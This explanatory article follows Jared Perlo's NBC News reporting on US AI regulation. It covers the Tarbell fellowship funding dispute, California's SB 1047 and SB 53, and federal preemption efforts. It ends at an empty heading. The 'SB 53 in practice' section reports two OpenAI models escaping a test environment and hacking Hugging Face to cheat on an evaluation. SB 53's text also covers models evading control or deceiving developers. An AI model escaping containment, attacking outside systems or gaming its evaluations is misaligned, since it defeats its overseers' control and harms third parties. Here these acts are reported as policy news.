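# Jared Perlo's NBC News coverage of US state and federal AI regulation

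## Who is Jared Perlo, and which AI policy stories has he covered?

Jared Perlo is a journalist who reports on artificial intelligence for NBC News. His policy stories follow a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI in the United States. State legislatures, especially California's, have been passing AI laws, while President Donald Trump wants to replace those laws with a single federal standard. Lawyers call this preemption, which means federal law overriding state law.

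Perlo has a background in policy research. His contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, lists him as a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It also lists him as a senior policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, a nonprofit concerned with the technology's risks. Before that, he worked on health, labour markets and technology policy on the policy team of J-PAL, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab at MIT, which is best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The biography is undated and does not mention NBC or include how long he held each post.

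That background probably helps his reporting, since someone who has worked at GovAI is unlikely to need an explanation of why a bill has a computing threshold in it. But a sceptic of AI regulation could fairly point out that both of his AI employers start from the view that advanced AI carries serious risks.

The NBC policy stories that carry his byline include:

- **September 2025:** Governor Gavin Newsom's signing, on the 29th, of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
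- **March 2026:** the White House's legislative framework for AI, released on the 20th. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, call it the clearest statement up to then of what the administration wanted from Congress.

As a network reporter, Perlo surely wrote more than two stories about AI policy in six months. Bylines and other outlets' citations can show that he covered an event, and public records can show what happened there. It takes reading the articles themselves to learn how he framed the story, whom he quoted and what he left out.

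Two turning points in the same dispute came before the earliest of these stories. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California AI safety bill, in September 2024. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* confirms the date. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. The Next Web (2026) reports that the vote was 99 to 1.

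In October 2025, NBC also reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. An argument followed about who paid the reporter, though the published accounts of the story do not name its author.

### The Tarbell fellowship

The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that pays for reporters' placements in newsrooms. The timing suggests that it paid for Perlo's, but does not confirm it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced layoffs in October 2025. That puts the fellow's arrival in September, the month of the SB 53 story. Tarbell also lists NBC News among the previous year's host newsrooms in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. But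 neither the Examiner article nor *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), the fullest account of the dispute, names the fellow.

The fellowship lasts a year. Fellows take a ten-week course in AI and journalism, attend a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, and spend nine months in a newsroom. For the 2025 class, the newsroom placement ran from September 2025 to May 2026, with stipends of up to $50,000 and a possible extension to 24 months. Pay has since gone up. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows with at least five years in journalism or AI. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Examiner.

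Inside the newsroom a fellow is, for most purposes, a junior reporter. Tani writes that The Verge largely treats its fellows that way. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC News, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told him that fellows answer to the host's editors and not to Tarbell. (Semafor, which published Tani's article, briefly had a Tarbell fellow of its own. It ended the agreement after several weeks without running any of the fellow's work.)

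Much of Tarbell's funding comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up to manage the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other funders. They include:

- the EA Infrastructure Fund (2023);
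- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (2024);
- the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of AI;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024 and 2025).

The Examiner puts the last two at between $100,000 and $1 million each. It also ties Tarbell's main backers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its members see preventing an AI catastrophe as one way to do that. The list also includes the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, which the label does not obviously fit.

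Tarbell says it keeps a firewall between its funding and the journalists' coverage. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that fellows and their host newsrooms have total autonomy. In its listing on the nonprofit jobs board Idealist, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the centre adds that it chooses whom to fund on merit and understanding, "not ideological alignment", and that the journalists follow their own investigations.

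A firewall of this kind applies only after a fellow arrives, and Tarbell's record on selection is a bit more awkward. For its 2025 class, it described ideal applicants as people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. For 2026, it asks instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative AI", which could include people who aren't worried about the risks. Concern about risk isn't an ideology, and plenty of people who build AI share it. Still, a programme that recruits for concern will tend to get reporters who find risk stories interesting, and that can affect their coverage even if nobody assigns them an angle.

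### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company was unhappy "not with the reporting, but with who paid for it". Its representatives pointed out that the author was on a Tarbell fellowship and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

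The missing disclosure seems the most solid criticism in this dispute. Readers of a story about OpenAI's treatment of the Future of Life Institute had an interest in knowing that the institute helped fund the reporter's salary, but according to Tani, they learned it only after OpenAI complained. The omission has no bearing on whether the story was true. Crosson made that point, accusing OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". A media executive at another outlet that has worked with Tarbell told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have been examining its own conduct. Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving and a former executive editor of Time, said the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions.

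The Examiner made a broader case by reviewing articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and it also found pieces on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, data security, cheating, and the energy use of data centres. AI reporters in general were covering roughly the same topics in 2025. The Examiner gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with AI reporters on ordinary salaries, so its review can't show whether the fellowship or the beat explains their choice of topics. It also acknowledges that some fellows wrote about positive uses of AI.

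Its observation about the layoffs is harder to answer. NBC was cutting staff to save money and still gained an AI reporter, because somebody else was paying. Donors can change how much coverage a subject gets by funding reporters to cover it, even if they never edit a story. Critics similarly told Tani that newsrooms were accepting free labour and tilting their coverage. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, but suggests that editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an outside body with a point of view.

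For policy reporting, one line of disclosure on one story doesn't quite settle the question, because the Future of Life Institute is a party to the fight over AI rules. Its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* has endorsers as far apart as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. The coalition behind the statement announced it in March 2026, with 34 principles under five themes, including corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Any reporter covering AI law will repeatedly encounter the institute, and the same question will come up each time if Tarbell pays that reporter.

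### Why states and Washington both claim the power to regulate AI

Both claims rest on the US Constitution. States have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and they don't need a specific clause to grant it. They have long been largely responsible for employment law, consumer protection and running elections, and AI is now used in all three. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but these include regulating commerce among the states, which easily covers software that a company sells nationwide. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law takes precedence. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law, for instance when nobody could obey both. If Congress has passed no law on a subject, a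 state law on it usually stands because there is no federal law for it to conflict with.

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so regulation has mostly fallen to the states, which explains much of what Perlo covers. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web. Some state measures are narrow. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* mentions bans on election deepfakes and rules for the government's own use of AI. Other measures affect business decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Connecticut began requiring employers that use AI in employment decisions to tell workers and applicants that they are dealing with it, and California legislators were advancing a bill to stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire people.

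Trump objects to the combined effect of these laws more than to any one of them. In November 2025 he posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He argues that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules slows American companies down and lets China catch up. The first point has some merit, since a company with one product and 50 sets of rules may end up building to the strictest. The states reply that a single standard has to exist before it can replace their laws, and that blocking those laws first would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules. Attorneys general from 40 states and territories, including Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders in May 2025 to oppose a ten-year block.

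A president cannot override state AI laws alone. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told PBS News that an executive order "can't just preempt state laws" without the democratic process. The design of the order Trump signed in December 2025 seems to reflect this limit. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains that the order relies on agency action and conditions on federal funding, and contains no express preemption. The firm advised businesses to keep complying with state AI laws. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), from the government-relations firm MultiState, likewise concludes that only Congress can fully stop the growth of these laws.

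The state laws at the centre of Perlo's coverage apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Companies need to know whether a law covers their models, and capability is open to dispute, so California's SB 53 uses computing power instead. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would have to run for about 116 days without stopping to reach that total. The law's heavier duties also depend on the size of the company, and eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* gives the cut-off as $500 million in revenue.

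Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a stand-in for a model's abilities, which are what legislators care about. If developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but, as Maginative notes, saw gaps in its computing thresholds.

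## What did California's two AI safety bills do, and why did only one become law?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models and penalised them if a model did serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their own safety plans and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. His stated reasons for the veto only partly explain why he signed one bill and not the other, since some of them also apply to SB 53.

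### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the earlier bill's duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, who would have followed standards set by a new state Board of Frontier Models.

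Under the vetoed bill, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The state attorney general could also have sued for damages. This liability would have applied to models that developers directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

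Business groups argued that the bill would drive away the industry. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but that this bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as its global hub. Eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

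In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a system, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

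Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI development. The blogger thezvi replied to Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes much of SB 1047, but it leaves out the ban on releasing risky models, which would have let the state overrule a company's own judgement.

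The complaint about targets doesn't explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and also ignores what people use them for. The big change between the two bills was in how much they demanded of companies. The burden on industry probably mattered more to him than his message suggests. (A more charitable reading is that he had asked for evidence first, and by the time he signed SB 53 he had a report.)

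### From the working group to SB 53

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the report endorsed no particular bill.

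The group's guiding principle was "trust but verify". AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so the group wanted them to disclose their risk assessments and outsiders to be able to check those assessments. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It also recommended independent evaluation, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangers that break no existing law.

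Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May, before the final report came out. Over the summer, the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to follow the recommendations. That version required annual third-party audits starting in 2030. The committee said the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow.

The audits didn't last. By early September, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", in the committee staff's words. Among other changes, they:

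- removed the audit requirement;
- raised the revenue line for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Losing the audits damaged the working group's design most, because an auditor is the obvious person to do the verifying. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but not to hire any.

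### What SB 53 requires

The law is about "catastrophic risk", and its definition is narrow. In the enacted text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

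- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and losses from separate incidents aren't added together. If a model carried out 100 unconnected thefts of $50 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but each theft would be far below the threshold.

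Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, if two independent companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one had revenue of $600 million last year while the other had $400 million, their duties differ as follows.

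| Duty | Revenue of $600 million | Revenue of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments | Basic facts only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
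| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

If the smaller company's revenue passes $500 million this year, it takes on the heavier duties in January. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose biggest model used 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, because it isn't a frontier developer.

The law centres on the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but it does make the company's promises binding. A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

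Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury;
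- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They may go to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

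Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. New York legislators had passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Who supported SB 53, and who didn't

Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to legislators, the company said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its main argument was that, without a legal duty, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, so the company would have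 to change little.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's 2025 letter to Newsom on the cost of state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This is a fairly weak argument against the bill, since few early-stage teams would meet its $500 million revenue threshold, or even the earlier threshold of $100 million.

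Meta was less visible, and neither it nor OpenAI appears on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. Wiener's office named both among the companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments, and said SB 53 would turn those commitments into law.

The trade groups made nearly the opposite complaint to OpenAI's. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, partly because its revenue threshold placed too few duties on small developers. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a powerful model with a comparatively small operation. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The trade groups wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and said that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their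 point about DeepSeek is a good one, but extending the full duties to small companies would have imposed the costs that OpenAI was warning about, and legislators chose to spare those companies.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Perlo's NBC story on the signing came three months before the law took effect. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), Newsom said that the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The working group's leaders gave it rather measured praise, saying that it "moves us towards" their principles.

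### SB 53 in practice

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. Both groups had backed SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both in 2025. The attorney general's office would neither confirm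 nor deny an investigation.

The case shows a problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them, because vague rules are harder to break. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow its framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's wording meant.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The law seems meant for this sort of event, but Pho reports that the state said it didn't meet the reporting threshold. That is understandable given the law's text, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack only if it does catastrophic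 harm. The clause on deceptive models comes closest, but it requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would at least have required safeguards before training began, but it's unclear whether they would have contained these models.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and tougher cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The request may not have been cynical, because OpenAI had just seen its own models behave in the way it wanted monitored.

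The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance law long predates SB 53 and doesn't depend on its thresholds. SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies, so an incident too small for its reporting rules can still lead to a lawsuit.

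In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They defend it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but think California must strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. They are not detached observers, because one of them, Cuéllar, co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic.

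A separate California bill, SB 813 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with independent assessment. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The audits dropped from SB 53 offered companies nothing in return.

Much of the evidence SB 53 is supposed to produce has yet to appear. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its anonymised summaries until 2027. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether the computing and revenue thresholds are still appropriate.

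## How have Congress and the Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws?

Congress came close to blocking laws like SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium that July. Since then the administration has tried lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements, while members of Congress have drafted narrower bills. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, although Colorado had replaced its main AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

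### The moratorium

The House version would have banned states outright from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate couldn't copy it because Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes to end debate. Under the Byrd Rule, reconciliation bills can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, such as a ban on state regulation.

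Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by making the ban a condition of funding. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, says states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that this version complied. The California news site CalMatters puts the new money at $500 million, or $10 million a state if split evenly. California could have turned that down to keep its laws, but a poorer state with bad broadband would have found it harder to refuse.

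Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz then agreed on a version that would have shortened the pause to five years, kept the BEAD condition, and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses.

The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn withdrew because she thought the compromise might make things worse. She told the Senate that it had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", in a speech Andrews quotes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass, and pointed out that the states had passed theirs. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in sponsoring an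 amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

The moratorium had more support among senators than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Four Republican senators had openly opposed it from the start, and with Democrats united against it, those four were enough to defeat it despite the 53-seat Republican majority. Once the deal collapsed, other supporters probably saw little point in voting to keep the moratorium.

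The best argument for the moratorium is that a company sells much the same AI model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who can't vote there. Supporters also said a pause would help Congress write a national framework. TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 53, made this argument for the five-year version.

Supporters of the moratorium have a good case for uniform rules, but that is a reason to pass a national standard, and the moratorium didn't contain one. It would have threatened 20 existing California laws and 30 pending proposals, by CalMatters' count. Ten years is also a very long pause for this technology, since ChatGPT wasn't yet three years old when the Senate voted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, added that the compromise's ban on "burdens" could lead to many lawsuits and create a different patchwork of state rules.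 That objection is hard for supporters to answer, because avoiding a patchwork was their main reason for wanting a pause.

The opposition outside Congress was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, state legislators from all 50 states, and groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals.

### The executive order of December 2025

Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws by November 2025. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. The White House then turned to an executive order, which Trump signed on 11 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

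The order's text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which of them the task force should consider challenging.
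- Within the same 90 days, Commerce had to declare states with laws on the list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the part of the programme's money that doesn't pay for building networks.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states signed binding agreements not to enforce them while receiving the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
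- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

The disclosure standard could matter most for SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law, but the order doesn't mention SB 53. Its only example of a state law it objects to is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it claims may force AI models to produce false results.

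None of this directly preempts state AI laws. An executive order can only tell federal officials how to use powers they already have, and preemption is Congress's job, as Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) points out. The order reflects these limits by applying the BEAD condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The administration replies that it wants Congress to act and is dealing with the worst state laws in the meantime. It also argues that some of those laws are already invalid because they interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. If so, a court would strike them down under the Constitution, and the order would only have directed lawyers to challenge them.

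That answer is coherent, but the administration's lawyers still have to persuade the courts. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states. A state law is therefore not unconstitutional merely because it has effects in other states. The claim about existing federal regulations is also difficult to defend because Congress has passed no general AI law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" (MacKenzie, in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*).

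The executive order might have an effect even if the administration doesn't win in court. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said its purpose was to "chill" state action. A legislator in a state that relies on federal grants may drop a bill to avoid the risk of losing them. The BEAD condition is still politically awkward, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a similar condition five months earlier.

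Trump justified the order by saying that companies need "a central source of approval" and can't go to 50 different ones. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a model before its release. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, made a better argument in a clip broadcast by PBS NewsHour, saying that states had already passed over 100 AI laws and were "running in 50 different directions". Some Republicans, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, still disliked the order. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president on preemption.

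### The framework of March 2026

The order also required White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The resulting National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence was released on 20 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes recommendations in seven policy areas. These have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

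In the framework, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Which laws this would cover depends largely on what counts as undue. The December order had already barred the drafters from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

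The first of those exemptions partly addresses Blackburn's objection to the moratorium. None of them clearly protects SB 53, which regulates the companies that develop models.

The White House also cautioned Congress against vague standards and "open-ended liability", according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. States can restrain AI companies through lawsuits as well as AI laws. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI, for example, doesn't depend on SB 53. A federal limit on developers' liability could weaken such suits even if Congress left every state AI statute in place.

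Republicans hadn't agreed on this question. Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on developers' liability, copyright, and repealing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. The White House wanted to let the courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

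The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". But the immediate obstacle was Congress, which had already failed twice to pass a law preempting state AI laws.

Searches found no page showing Perlo's byline on NBC stories about the December order or the framework, so his credit for the framework story is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether he covered the Colorado case, the later bills in Congress or the White House's September agreement with AI companies.

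### The Colorado case and the FTC

Colorado was the first target. In April 2026, its 2024 AI Act faced court challenges from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. No court ruled on them. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

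The outcome in Colorado is the closest the administration has come to a victory over a state, but it's hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. Colorado's legislators had amended the act before, so they already had doubts about it. The outcome also set no precedent, so it doesn't show other states whether a similar law would survive in court.

The FTC tried a different legal route. On 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the theory set out in the order, federal law would override a state law that made a company alter a model's truthful answers, because the company couldn't obey it without breaking the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The proposed statement applies this theory to laws like Colorado's original act, calling them "impliedly preempted" to the extent that they conflict with federal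 regulation.

It is difficult to show that a state law requires a false answer. Suppose a hiring tool scores older applicants lower and a state makes the developer correct for that. The FTC could call the correction a distortion, but the state could reply that the original scores were wrong. Courts would have to settle such disputes case by case, and an agency's policy statement doesn't bind them. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November, the statement was still a proposal.

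### From three years of preemption to a "floor"

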